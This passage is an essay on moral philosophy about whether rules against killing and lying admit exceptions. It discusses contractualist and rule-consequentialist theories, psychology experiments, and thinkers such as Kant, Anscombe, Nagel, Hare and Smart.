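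The people who always refused are harder to interpret, because they may have believed that nobody should touch another person's property without permission, or they may have imagined a furious neighbour. But few of them can have treated the property rule as absolute. Levine and colleagues assigned people to the different offers at random, and the vast majority of those who read about the threat to Hank's son approved of damaging the property. Most of the people who refused $1 million would presumably have approved in that case too.

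### Are rules a cheap substitute for bargaining?

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues offer a general theory that would explain both the rules and the exceptions. Contractualism is the view that an act is right if the people it affects would agree to it, or to a rule allowing it. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and brainpower. The theory is about how people think, and leaves open whether they ought to think that way.

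In the ideal case, everyone affected by a decision would sit down and bargain. One standard prediction of what they would agree to is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. Suppose two people must divide 10 tokens that are worth $1 each to the first person and $2 each to the second. If the first receives *x* tokens, the product of their gains is

*x* × 2(10 − *x*),

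which is largest when *x* is 5. The first person then gains $5 and the second $10. Giving all the tokens to the second would produce $20 instead of $15, but the first would get nothing and has no reason to agree.

Real bargaining takes too long for most decisions, so people use shortcuts. They can imagine what the others would say, or rely on what people agreed to in similar cases. They can also adopt a standard that covers many cases at once, such as "leave other people's property alone." Hank then doesn't have to find out how each neighbour feels about blue paint. This rule works badly when a stranger turns up with $1 million, and people may then go back to imagining the negotiation.

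People still need a way to tell when to go back to bargaining in their heads. If Hank has to work out what his neighbour would accept before he can tell whether the rule has gone wrong, the rule has saved him no effort. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has no simple solution, and suggest that people may start bargaining again when a situation strikes them as unusual. If so, people could keep following a bad rule for years as long as the cases looked familiar.

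The theory can explain why people condemn the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, since the healthy patient would hardly agree to it. But its prediction depends on when the bargaining takes place. If all six bargained before knowing which of them would be healthy, they might well agree to the operation, because it would raise each person's chance of surviving from one in six to five in six. The theory needs to specify which bargain people imagine, and the study with the unreasonable neighbour suggests that they often imagine bargaining with the actual person.

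Levine and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't cover everything. People condemn some victimless acts, and they feel a duty to care for their children without imagining any negotiation. Many also object when a desperate worker accepts terrible pay, even though both sides agreed to the deal and benefit from it.

Other researchers published replies to the theory in June 2026. One argues that the theory overlooks institutions, which store agreements so that people needn't negotiate them again. These agreements can become rigid, which creates new reasons to negotiate. The old English law of self-defence fits this pattern quite well, since jurors who found it too strict worked around it.

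In another reply, critics object that people don't experience moral rules as bargains. People feel that the rules come from outside and that they aren't free to change or ignore them. The critics think this feeling is the most distinctive feature of morality, and that a theory which omits it isn't really about moral thinking. A defender could answer that a rule may begin as a bargain but not feel like one to people who learned it as children. The children of the Glerk parents who banned purple berries had no part in making that rule, and to them it would probably have felt like a fact about the world. This answer preserves the bargaining theory as an account of where rules come from, but it gives less support to the claim that people are bargaining in their heads when they refuse to break one.

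### Learning whether to trust a rule

People might also follow moral rules more or less strictly because of how their earlier decisions turned out. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant worked through 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and a simple comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, they read about the outcome. For half of them, following the rule always turned out badly and breaking it turned out well. For the other half it was the reverse.

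In the first experiment, among participants who saw cost–benefit reasoning succeed, the share who chose it rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. Among those who saw rules succeed, the share who chose against the rule fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The groups also differed afterwards in their general views about harming some people to help others.

The effect on behaviour outside the dilemmas was smaller. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that supports infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from the others. The third experiment, with about twice as many participants, found no clear effect on donations across the whole group, but did find one among people whose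 choices suggested they had learned something about rules in general. The fourth found the same in a follow-up about two hours later, which participants thought was run by different researchers.

People seem to have found it harder to learn to trust rules than to distrust them. When Maier and colleagues fitted statistical models to the choices in the second experiment, most people who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed appeared to have learned about that way of deciding, while most who had seen rules succeed appeared to have learned a cruder lesson about whether to act or do nothing. Maier and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that following the rule means telling the truth in one dilemma and leaving someone alone in the next, so people may not notice that the same policy keeps working.

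The experiments probably exaggerate how fast people learn in ordinary life, where the same policy sometimes works and sometimes fails. Even so, almost a third of the participants in the first experiment still followed the rule in the last dilemma, even though following rules had never turned out well. The second experiment also measured how people felt about imagining normally harmful acts that would do no damage, such as firing a prop gun, and the two groups reacted about equally. A dozen good or bad results can apparently change what people choose without making violence any less unpleasant to think about.

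### What does it mean to resist exceptions?

People can accept an exception to a moral rule and still think the act breaks the rule. *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006) found that participants distinguished between whether an act violates a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. In Ross's example, a man breaks a promise to keep an appointment so that he can help accident victims, and most people would say he did the right thing. If researchers ask only whether he broke a rule, people will look stricter than they are. Similarly, in the experiments on literal wording, participants interpreted a rule more literally when they could judge blame separately.

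How strict people's answers are also depends on whether they judge one option alone or both together. According to Bartels (2008), people who judged a harmful decision by itself were influenced by the moral rules they endorsed. When people judged both options together, they were influenced by the total harm, and it no longer mattered whether the harm was done or allowed. This may be why "never kill an innocent person" sounds more convincing on its own than next to a list of the people who will die if someone obeys it.

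People make exceptions even to the rule against killing. The play *Terror* asks its audience to judge a fighter pilot who shot down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board because it was heading for a stadium that held 70,000. Maier and colleagues report that about 36% of those who saw it found him guilty, so most were unwilling to convict a man for deliberately killing innocent people. Theatregoers aren't a representative sample, though, and some who voted to acquit may have thought the pilot did wrong but didn't deserve prison.

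People resist exceptions to "do not kill" in that they don't usually look for them unless asked, want a large benefit before accepting one, and may go on stating the rule without it afterwards. This is compatible with a pro tanto duty of great weight, which strong enough reasons can still outweigh. Some people may hold the rule as an absolute, but surveys can't easily identify them, because a person who refuses to kill one to save a thousand might refuse whatever the number or might agree to do it for a million.

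## Is there a case for absolute rules that does not rest on their usefulness?

Theories about trust and coordination justify strict rules by their benefits to a community, so they support a rule only while those benefits last. If killing an innocent person would do more good than harm, even after counting the damage to trust, a believer in an absolute ban needs another reason to refuse. Immanuel Kant, Elizabeth Anscombe, Thomas Nagel and the Catholic philosophers Germain Grisez and John Finnis offered such reasons, though they didn't all defend the same ban.

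### Lying to a murderer

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, points out that Kant had published no such view, and that the example was already a stock one, as trolley cases are now. Kant defended the view anyway, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). The householder can't keep quiet, because in the traditional story the murderer has drawn his sword and will kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no.

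Kant's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Contracts, and the rights that rest on them, depend on people being able to rely on one another's statements.
2. Anyone who tells a lie undermines that reliance, whatever his motive.
3. A lie therefore wrongs humanity in general, even if it wrongs nobody in particular.
4. No advantage can justify such a wrong, so nobody may lie, even to a murderer.

Kant also distinguished harming someone from wronging him. A householder who truthfully answers yes may harm his friend but does not wrong him, because the friend has no right to demand a lie. A liar, however, is answerable for whatever follows. If the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the householder says he isn't there, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street. If the householder instead says yes, neighbours may catch the murderer while he searches the rooms. Such accidents can happen,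 but a householder who expects the truth to get his friend killed has little reason to rely on one.

The second premise is hard to believe. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce promises made at sword-point, and people still sign contracts. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. Kant could reply that he wasn't predicting a collapse of trust. He thought exceptions destroy the universality that makes something a principle. But the rule "tell the truth, except to someone trying to commit murder" can apply to everybody in the same way.

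Kant was less strict about killing. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, also from 1797, he wrote that if the people of an island decided to disband and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. He therefore couldn't have accepted "do not kill" in its broad form. His principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means better supports a ban on killing the innocent, since the surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs seems to do that. But the principle needs an explanation of why using people is so bad, which Nagel later tried to give.

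### Acts that nobody should consider

In 1956 Oxford University gave an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe, who taught there, opposed the degree. In *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956) she accepted that the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, given the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender. She still called the bombings murder, because Truman had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to an end.

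Anscombe was not a pacifist, and thought a state could order deliberate killing to protect its people. By "innocent" she meant "not harming", whether or not the person was morally blameless. Soldiers may therefore attack a sleeping enemy camp, even one full of reluctant conscripts, but they may not attack a farmer whose wheat feeds the enemy's troops.

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, turned on her fellow philosophers, including Ross, for teaching that a large enough benefit could justify killing the innocent. Her main example was a court that executes a man it knows to be innocent:

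1. Some acts are unjust only in certain circumstances. It is normally unjust to destroy a man's machine, but perhaps not if blowing it up would divert a flood.
2. Punishing a man for something he clearly didn't do is unjust in all circumstances, because it is a model case of what "unjust" means.
3. A good person is just, and a just person never acts unjustly, whatever he fears or hopes will follow.
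4. A good person therefore never takes part in such a punishment.

Anscombe wrote that she did not want to argue with anyone who thought in advance that executing an innocent person might be open to consideration, because "he shows a corrupt mind". She was gentler about people actually facing the choice, whom she considered only tempted. When an audience asked about a government that had to execute an innocent man to prevent a nuclear war, she objected that the example allowed only two options, when the officials might instead pretend to agree and then arrange for the man to escape. She also suspected that people who practise approving of dreadful acts in imaginary emergencies become more willing to approve of them when there is no emergency.

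This argument has some force. Most of us would be alarmed by a man who considered poisoning his aunt and decided against it because he would inherit too little. But a consequentialist can agree that people should have characters that rule out even considering such a murder, since people with those characters do less harm. A critic can also accept that the execution is unjust but deny the third premise, arguing that a good person would commit one injustice to prevent a nuclear war.

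Anscombe knew that the third premise needed further support from an account of human nature and human flourishing, which she thought no English philosopher of the time could provide. She noted that a believer in divine law can simply say that God forbids the act. For everyone else, her argument works better as a description of what absolutists believe than as a reason to agree with them.

### Justifying a killing to its victim

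Writing during the Vietnam War, Nagel (1972) tried in *War and Massacre* to explain absolute rules without appealing to their usefulness. His argument starts from ordinary quarrels. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but shouldn't mock the driver's accent or let down his tyres. Nagel's principle is that hostility must be aimed at its true object, and that something about the person who suffers it must make it appropriate. Soldiers may therefore machine-gun a man who is throwing grenades at them, but may not distract him by machine-gunning his wife and children nearby.

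Nagel connected this with what one could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone on a sinking ship, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others," but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. If a killer must be able to justify the killing to the victim in particular, and nobody can justify killing a harmless person as a means in this way, then no benefit to others can make such a killing right.

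Nagel recognised that a utilitarian would be willing to explain the bombing of Hiroshima to its victims and would expect a reasonable victim to see the point. He answered that this is really a justification to the world at large, and that treating someone horribly creates a special relation to that person, which calls for more. He admitted that the idea needed further development.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related objection in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she is late. In one version, Wilfred is lying injured beside the road and will die unless she stops. In the other, he is stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get past only by running him over. Many people think Maria may leave Wilfred by the road but must give up her own life rather than run him over. Yet Wilfred loses his life either way, and Carlsmith sees no reason for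 him to prefer one death to the other. It is odd that Maria should have to die because of a distinction that doesn't matter to the person it is meant to protect.

Carlsmith thinks it is circular to reply that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, because that assumes killing him is the greater wrong. He applies the same objection to the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it. He allows for practical defences, such as the value of dividing up responsibilities clearly, but those rest on usefulness. A better reply is that people do seem to care how others treat them, apart from what they lose. A dying patient might well be more disturbed to learn that his doctor was letting him die for his kidneys than that the doctor was busy with someone else. Anyone who makes this reply still has to show that this concern outweighs any number of lives.

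Nagel's own absolutism is less demanding than it sounds. He thought that if the harm from refusing to kill was overwhelming and extremely certain, a person might find it impossible to refuse. Even then, he wrote, the killing "does not become all right". The person is in a "moral blind alley" through no fault of their own. On this view, nothing can justify murder, but refusing to commit it may sometimes be wrong too. This may describe a terrible choice accurately, but it gives the person facing it very little guidance.

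### Choosing against a basic good

Grisez and Finnis belong to the natural-law tradition, which derives moral rules from what is good for human beings. They call life, knowledge, friendship and some other things "basic goods", meaning that they are worth having for their own sake. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez says that most moral rules have exceptions. If you promise to go sailing with a friend and wake up with what seems to be appendicitis, you can break the promise, because no reasonable friend would want you to keep it. But he says some rules have no exceptions, just as no change in a patient's condition could make pure strychnine a healthy diet.

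The natural-law argument against killing can be put like this:

1. Human life is a basic good, and anyone who intentionally kills chooses to destroy an instance of it.
2. Such a choice needs a justification, which could only be that it brings about a greater good.
3. No common scale exists on which to measure one person's life against another's, so it makes no sense to call the lives saved a greater good than the life destroyed.
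4. Nothing can therefore justify the choice.

The philosopher Christopher Tollefsen applied this to Hiroshima in an exchange published by Public Discourse. He asked what made the American lives saved a greater good than the lives of the Japanese women and children who died. The lives saved didn't contain all the good in the lives lost plus something more.

Tollefsen is right that one life doesn't replace another. But if nobody can compare lives at all, it is hard to explain why a lifeboat crew with time for one trip should rescue ten people instead of one. A natural lawyer could appeal to fairness, since people who didn't know which group they would be in would all want the boat to go to the ten. However, the same reasoning might also justify the surgeon's operation.

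The second premise is doubtful as well. If the outcomes can't be compared, then refusing to kill doesn't lead to a greater good either. Anyone making the argument needs to explain why destroying a life requires a special justification when letting several people die does not, which is the kind of distinction Carlsmith questions.

The argument also seems to protect more people than Anscombe's, because a murderer's life is as much a basic good as anyone else's. Grisez therefore thought the traditional permission for capital punishment was theologically questionable, while Kant thought the state had a duty to execute murderers.

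### Why bans need not conflict

Absolute duties to help would soon contradict one another, as in the case of the three drowning people and the single rope. But fifty bans on intentional acts can all be absolute, because a person can obey them all by doing none of the forbidden acts. Anscombe's list of acts that the Jewish and Christian tradition forbids outright includes treachery, by which she meant winning someone's confidence in a grave matter and then handing him over to his enemies. Suppose Kant's householder has promised to hide his friend, and that lying and treachery are both absolutely forbidden. He mustn't say no, which would be a lie, or yes, which would be treachery. He can still say nothing, although the murderer will probably kill him for it.

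When a duty to help conflicts with an absolute ban, absolutists follow the ban. Tollefsen says that if a man can feed his family only by committing murder, he may not feed them. Tollefsen accepts that the consequences of refusing may be awful, particularly when wicked people have arranged them, but he sees no case in which obeying one absolute ban would mean breaking another.

This holds only if every absolute rule forbids an action. If "never abandon a wounded comrade" were also absolute, a soldier might be unable to obey it without killing a civilian. Consistency is also weak support for a set of rules. Bans on whistling and dancing would be consistent with each other, but nobody would think this a reason to let people die rather than whistle.

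### Two ways out of a cave

Under the doctrine of double effect, the absolute ban covers only intended deaths. An act that causes an unintended death may be allowed if it isn't wrong in itself and does enough good. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik, 2024) describes two cases that Anscombe used. A potholer is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping other people behind him as the water rises. In the first case, they can escape by blowing him up with dynamite. In the second, they can open another exit by moving a large rock, which will roll down and crush his head.

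If they use the dynamite, they kill him as a means of clearing the way. If they move the rock, his death doesn't help them escape, since they would get out just as easily if he weren't there. The doctrine therefore forbids the dynamite but may permit moving the rock.

Anscombe expected many philosophers to "pour scorn" on this, since the potholer ends up dead either way. She answered that people who would move the rock but not light the fuse show that they reject any policy of using innocent deaths to get what they want. But she also suggested that moving the rock might be murder, because the potholer's death was so certain. Stuchlik objects that this reasoning would also seem to condemn attacks on military targets near where civilians live, which defenders of the doctrine have traditionally allowed.

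Under the doctrine, the rule against intentionally killing the innocent needs no exception for a case like the rock, because the rule doesn't apply to it. But whether the rule applies then depends heavily on how one describes the act. Nagel imagines an air force bombing a village of a hundred people, twenty of whom it believes to be guerrillas. A critic says that the pilots kill everyone as a means of killing the guerrillas. The air force replies that its means is to bomb the area where the guerrillas are, and that the other deaths are a side effect. Nagel preferred a plainer distinction, between what we do to people and what merely happens to them as a result. He thought it obvious that the pilots slaughter the villagers, whatever they say they intend. His view seems right about the village, but it also makes moving the rock harder to excuse.

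### Are the exceptions hidden in the wording?

A sceptic may object that the rule against murder is absolute only because of how its terms are defined. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, everyone can agree never to commit it, including a general who thinks that bombing cities is justified. Anscombe objected that, on this definition, the commandment forbids killing only in cases where people shouldn't kill. The longer rule, "never intentionally kill an innocent person", looks better, but the sceptic will say that the words "innocent" and "intentionally" already contain exceptions for enemy soldiers and side effects.

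Grisez replies that a description can be specific without already implying that the act is wrong. His example is "getting rid of unwanted children by killing them". One can tell whether an act fits that description before deciding whether it is wrong, so the claim that such acts are always wrong is not a truism.

As Stuchlik reconstructs her answer, Anscombe holds that murder has a hard core, the intentional killing of the innocent, surrounded by a fuzzy border of unintended killings. A man who burns down a house for the insurance, without caring whether anyone is inside, is a murderer if somebody dies. But suppose a man is rushing a bomb out of town, and a policeman who doesn't know about it jumps onto his car and blocks his view. If the driver swerves to shake him off and the policeman dies, nobody would call it murder. People have to consider what was necessary and how much was at stake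 only in the border area. If Alfred kills innocent Betty to save five others, he has murdered her, and a philosopher who approves is approving of a murder.

Because people disagree about Alfred, this answers the charge that the rule is empty. Unlike ordinary exceptions, the exclusions depend on who the victim is and what the killer intends, so Alfred can't escape the ban by pointing to a sixth or seventh person he would save.

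But somebody still has to decide what to exclude. Anscombe discusses "titles to kill", such as a possible title to kill tyrants. To claim this title, a man must kill the tyrant because he is a tyrant, so one who shoots him out of sexual jealousy couldn't claim it. Whether the title exists doesn't depend on how much good a particular killing would do. Yet people presumably accept such a title partly because tyrants cause so much suffering. If so, consequences can influence the rule's boundaries, even if a killer may not appeal to them afterwards.

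### Killing one to prevent five killings

Suppose five people are each about to murder somebody, and Ann can stop them all only by killing Ben, who is innocent. A constraint against killing forbids her to kill him. But if killing an innocent person is terrible, it seems strange to forbid one such killing when it would prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Hurley (2013) notes in *Paradox of Deontology* that it also arises for lies and injuries.

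Nagel responds that absolutism requires us never to murder, but doesn't require us to do whatever it takes to prevent murder. This states the position more than it defends it. A common defence is that each of us is responsible for our own acts in a way that we aren't for other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this concern with oneself has a "narcissistic flavor", as if Ann let five people die to keep her hands clean. Nagel points out that killing Ben could dirty her hands only if it were already wrong for some other reason. That seems correct, but we still need to know what that reason is.

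Frances Kamm bases the constraint on Ben instead of Ann. She argues that constraints reflect the high status of persons, which she calls inviolability. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not kill him, even for a good purpose. If morality allowed Ann to kill Ben, it would allow people to kill any of us in similar circumstances, including the five, and everyone's status would be lower. If it forbids her, the five will die but keep their status, because that status depends on what others may do to them, not on what others actually do. Ann therefore can't increase anyone's inviolability by killing Ben, so the constraint no longer seems paradoxical.

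Shelly Kagan replied that people could have a different kind of status, based on how much others may do to save them. If Ann may kill Ben to save the five, everyone is less inviolable but more "saveable", and Kamm needs to show that inviolability matters more. The five might prefer to be more saveable. Kamm's argument may also be wishful thinking, since a high status would be nice to have even if we don't have it.

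Other defences are more limited. Henning (2025) appeals to "normative inertia", the idea that it is generally harder to justify changing course than staying on it. This supports a ban on killing one person to save another, but it isn't obvious that it could support a ban on killing one to save a million.

Richard Yetter Chappell argues that constraints fail to take the five potential victims seriously. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) compares four outcomes. In a toy calculation, each ordinary murder has a value of −1.

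| Outcome | Deaths | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does nothing, and the five murders go ahead | 5 | −5 |
| Ann kills Ben and prevents the five murders | 1 | Below −5 |
| Ann kills Ben, but fails to prevent the others | 6 | −6 or above |
| Ann kills Ben for fun, and the others go ahead | 6 | −6 |

A believer in the constraint thinks Ann should do nothing, and presumably hopes she does nothing, so the second outcome must score below −5. The third can't score below −6, since killing Ben in the hope of saving people is no worse than killing him for fun. The second and third outcomes therefore differ by less than 1, which means that once Ann has killed Ben, whether five more people die matters less than one ordinary murder. Chappell thinks this is plainly false, and concludes in *Preference and Prevention* (2022) that we must reject constraints. The argument counts against any constraint that applies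 to Ann, absolute or not.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya accepts that we should prefer the five killings over Ben's. He argues that once the five are in danger and only a wrongful killing could save them, "the damage has been done", and Ben's death just makes matters worse. Chappell replies that this is wrong about the five, who are still alive, and that if Ben is already dead, everyone should desperately hope his death at least saves them.

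A deontologist might reject the single scale. The question of whether Ann should kill Ben concerns what she may do to him, whereas only the five are at stake in whether her attempt to save them succeeds, since Ben is dead either way. The strengths of our preferences on these two questions may not add up as the table assumes. This reply is reasonable, but it means giving up a fairly natural picture of how preferences fit together.

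An absolutist could also reply that the rest of us should hope Ann kills Ben, even though she mustn't. Chappell asks why Ann should then care more about avoiding a wrong than about doing what everyone rightly wants her to do. But people sometimes have a duty to work against the outcome they hope for. A defence lawyer who knows that her client is dangerous may hope he goes to prison and still have a duty to do her best for him. This example is awkward for an absolutist, though, since lawyers have that duty mainly because it makes trials work better.

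## Is it rational to follow a good rule when it gives the wrong answer?

A defence lawyer must do her best for a dangerous client because trials work better if lawyers have that duty. Anyone who follows a rule for its results will sooner or later meet a case where breaking it would do more good. An absolutist can reply that the act is wrong in itself, but someone who values the rule for its results needs a different answer.

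Suppose an army forbids its soldiers to kill prisoners. A patrol behind enemy lines captures a man it can neither guard nor take along. If it lets him go, he will report its position and ten soldiers will die. The patrol leader is right about all of this. If only results matter, he should kill the prisoner. But the army may be right to make no exception for such cases, because other patrol leaders would use the exception when they were merely frightened or in a hurry. It may even be right to court-martial him if he kills the prisoner.

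Larry Alexander, in *The Gap* (1991), considers this question central to the problem of law. The gap is between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require. It can remain even with the best possible rule, since patrols might misuse an exception more often than they used it well. Alexander accepts the odd result that it can be right to punish people "for breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons".

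Alexander argues that people too fallible to judge a single case could still write a good rule for thousands, because they may have more expertise or better conditions for thinking when they write it. An army lawyer writing a rule has several months and the records of past wars, but a patrol leader has only a few minutes and is trying to stay alive.

### The army's view and the patrol leader's

Schauer calls the problem an "asymmetry of authority". If the patrol leader thinks that disobeying is best, it may be irrational or even immoral for him to obey. But the army knows that patrol leaders are often wrong when they think this, and it may be just as rational for the army to stop him from disobeying. He is deciding about one prisoner, while the army is choosing a policy for all prisoners.

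A good policy will still produce some bad results. Schauer compares a procedure that leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases with one that leads to ten. Critics of the better procedure can point to six real injustices, but that is no reason to switch to the worse one. He likens these critics to someone who throws a double six and concludes that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

The army could punish everyone who breaks the rule, including those who turn out to be right. American courts do something similar when they refuse to hear evidence that the police seized illegally, even if seizing it was for the best. Schauer thinks this would work, but that officials would find it hard to punish people whose decisions turned out well. He suggests punishing only those who turn out to be wrong, but very severely, so that a patrol leader would have to be almost certain he was right before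 he killed anyone. Alexander objects that this may still allow too many unjustified killings, and that officials would find it hard to punish honest mistakes too.

Another possible rule is "do not kill prisoners unless killing is best, even counting the harm to this rule". Alexander points out that this rule would be almost worthless, since every patrol would again decide for itself. Schauer proposes giving rules extra weight. For example, the army might forbid killing a prisoner unless this saved at least 20 more lives than it took. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the patrol leader would have to obey even though disobeying would save nine more lives than it took.

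The patrol leader might try to close the gap in his own mind by deciding before the mission never to kill a prisoner, and then not thinking about it again. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that it can be rational to carry out an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if the habit of doing so serves a person well in the long run. In *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, Sherwin (2016) replies that the gap remains, because the patrol leader can avoid reconsidering only by ignoring the evidence in front of him. She recalls W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship and sent it to sea, where it sank with its passengers.

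That seems right if a patrol leader knows he has found an exception. But real patrol leaders only believe they have, and how often people in their position are wrong is also evidence about whether they are right.

### How often would the exceptions be mistakes?

Some invented numbers show how much this evidence can matter. Suppose that in one case in 10,000 breaking a rule really would be for the best. People always recognise these true exceptions, but they also mistake one ordinary case in 100 for an exception. In a million cases, this is what they do:

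| | They break the rule | They keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **True exceptions** | 100 | 0 |
| **Ordinary cases** | 9,999 | 989,901 |

People break the rule 10,099 times, and about 99% of those times they are mistaken. This happens even though they judge 99 out of 100 ordinary cases correctly, because true exceptions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. The tests for chemical weapons have the same problem when few governments use such weapons.

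Letting people act on their own judgement therefore pays only if

100 × (good done by a true exception) > 9,999 × (harm done by a mistake).

A true exception must do about 100 times as much good as a mistake does harm. If people recognised only half of the true exceptions, that ratio would have to be about 200 to 1.

If these figures applied to prisoners, the patrol leader should obey the rule. Killing the prisoner would certainly take one life, and it would save the ten soldiers only if this case were a true exception. The chance of that is about 1%, so the killing would save an average of a tenth of a life.

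This argument supports a very strict rule, but not an absolute one. With the same figures, a policy of killing one person whenever it seemed necessary to save 500 would do more good than harm. A defender of the absolute rule can reply that the figures would change, because emergencies on that scale are much rarer. If only one case in ten million were a true exception, it would have to do about 100,000 times as much good as a mistake does harm to justify the policy, but a large enough benefit would still do so. The argument supports an absolute ban only if mistakes become more likely at least as fast as the benefits grow, and nothing guarantees that they do.

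The result also depends on who is judging. If a second person independently checked every supposed exception, with the same low error rate as the first, only about half of the exceptions they both accepted would be mistakes. But two officers on the same patrol probably share the same bad information and the same fear, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Someone with unusually good evidence needn't assume that he is as likely to be wrong as everyone else.

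### Is it superstitious to keep the rule?

Utilitarians, who judge everything by its effect on happiness or well-being, have argued about this since the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill thought that people need "secondary principles", such as rules against murder and theft, because they can't work out how every act will affect general happiness. He compared these principles to the *Nautical Almanack*, a book of astronomical tables that sailors take to sea because they have no time to do the calculations on board.

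This makes the principles sound like rules of thumb. But in *Utilitarianism*, Mill also defined the standard of morality as "the rules for human conduct" that would give everyone the best existence if people followed them. That sounds more like a theory in which an act is right because it follows a good rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* calls it controversial whether Mill held such a theory.

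Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, used the almanac example to argue the opposite. Suppose the almanac's tables were right only 99% of the time, while a long calculation always gave the correct position. Sailors in a hurry would sensibly use the tables. But it would be absurd for a sailor who had done the calculation and was sure of it to follow the tables anyway. Smart thought it equally absurd to keep a moral rule when one knows that breaking it would prevent misery, and called this "superstitious rule-worship".

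Smart added that if sailors often made mistakes in the long calculation, trusting the tables could be sensible after all. He thought people considering divorce were in this position, since they tend to exaggerate their own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to their children. The patrol leader is in the same position. Smart would therefore often agree with defenders of strict rules about what to do. But if someone has already allowed for his own errors and bias and still concludes that he should break the rule, Smart asks "what good reason remains for keeping the rule?"

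Smart was also less troubled by the gap than Alexander. He imagined a man who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thought the rescue was wrong but that people should praise it to encourage others to rescue strangers. He also thought it could be right to break a secret promise to a dying friend by giving the friend's money to a hospital instead of a jockey club, and right for others to condemn this if they found out. His position is consistent, but a society that followed his advice would sometimes condemn people for doing what it should have hoped they would do.

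### Judging the rule instead of the act

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, offers a different reply to critics of strict rules. On what he calls the summary view, a rule sums up decisions that turned out well, and anyone may set it aside when their case differs. But some rules define a practice. A batter who argues that he should get a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole doesn't understand baseball. Rawls thinks promising is similar. People make promises so that others can plan, which would be impossible if "breaking it was best on the whole" were an accepted excuse. He allows that keeping a promise might have consequences so severe that the practice itself excuses breaking it.

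Rawls applies the same idea to a standard objection, that utilitarians would hang an innocent man to deter crime. He asks who would have the authority to do it, and imagines an institution called "telishment", under which officials may secretly frame innocent people during a crime wave. Nobody could check whether the officials were abusing this power, and people would wonder whether each convicted person was guilty. A utilitarian would therefore have good reason to reject the institution, even if a single hanging might do good.

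This works well for judges, but less well for killing in general. Rawls notes that people can throw a ball without playing baseball, but they can't steal a base without playing it. Killing is like throwing a ball, since it doesn't need a practice to define it. Someone on the footbridge can ask whether to push the stranger without misunderstanding what killing is. Even a judge can ask whether to keep acting as a judge, just as a chess player can leave the game if the building catches fire.

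In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the "intuitive" level, people follow fairly simple principles, learned so thoroughly that breaking them feels terrible. At the "critical" level, they work out which principles would do the most good if people absorbed them in this way. An archangel with perfect information and no bias could manage with critical thinking alone, but human beings under pressure can't, so Hare would advise the patrol leader to follow the principles he was brought up with.

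Hare's view answers the charge of rule worship, because people have chosen the rule for its results and have a reason not to recalculate in an emergency. But they still have to decide when to follow the rule and when to recalculate. Bernard Williams also doubted that one person could both feel bound by a rule and see that feeling as a useful habit. A patrol leader who thinks of his horror at killing prisoners this way may find that it weakens when he most needs it.

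Brad Hooker went further in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), using rules to determine which acts are right as well as to guide people's thinking. Under his rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted it. Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, describes a dilemma critics pose for this theory. If people may break the code whenever this does more good, the theory becomes ordinary consequentialism. If they may not, it is incoherent, because people must care about good results and yet choose worse ones.

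The collapse is avoidable because a code that made an exception for every beneficial breach would be hard to teach, and people couldn't rely on each other to keep it. Schauer makes a related point against David Lyons's argument that the two theories recommend the same acts. Lyons is right if the person following a rule can rewrite it on the spot in unlimited detail, but most rules exist because the person who makes them is not the one who applies them.

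Hooker answers the charge of incoherence by denying that a rule-consequentialist must start with an overriding aim of doing the most good. People can accept the theory because it fits their moral convictions and explains what those convictions have in common. Rajczi (2016) writes in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Utilitarianism* that many philosophers long thought the objection decisive, but that Hooker's reply has made that position less secure.

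The reply keeps the theory consistent, but it may not satisfy Smart. If the best explanation of a rule is that it prevents suffering, he can still ask why anyone should follow it when they know that doing so will cause more.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

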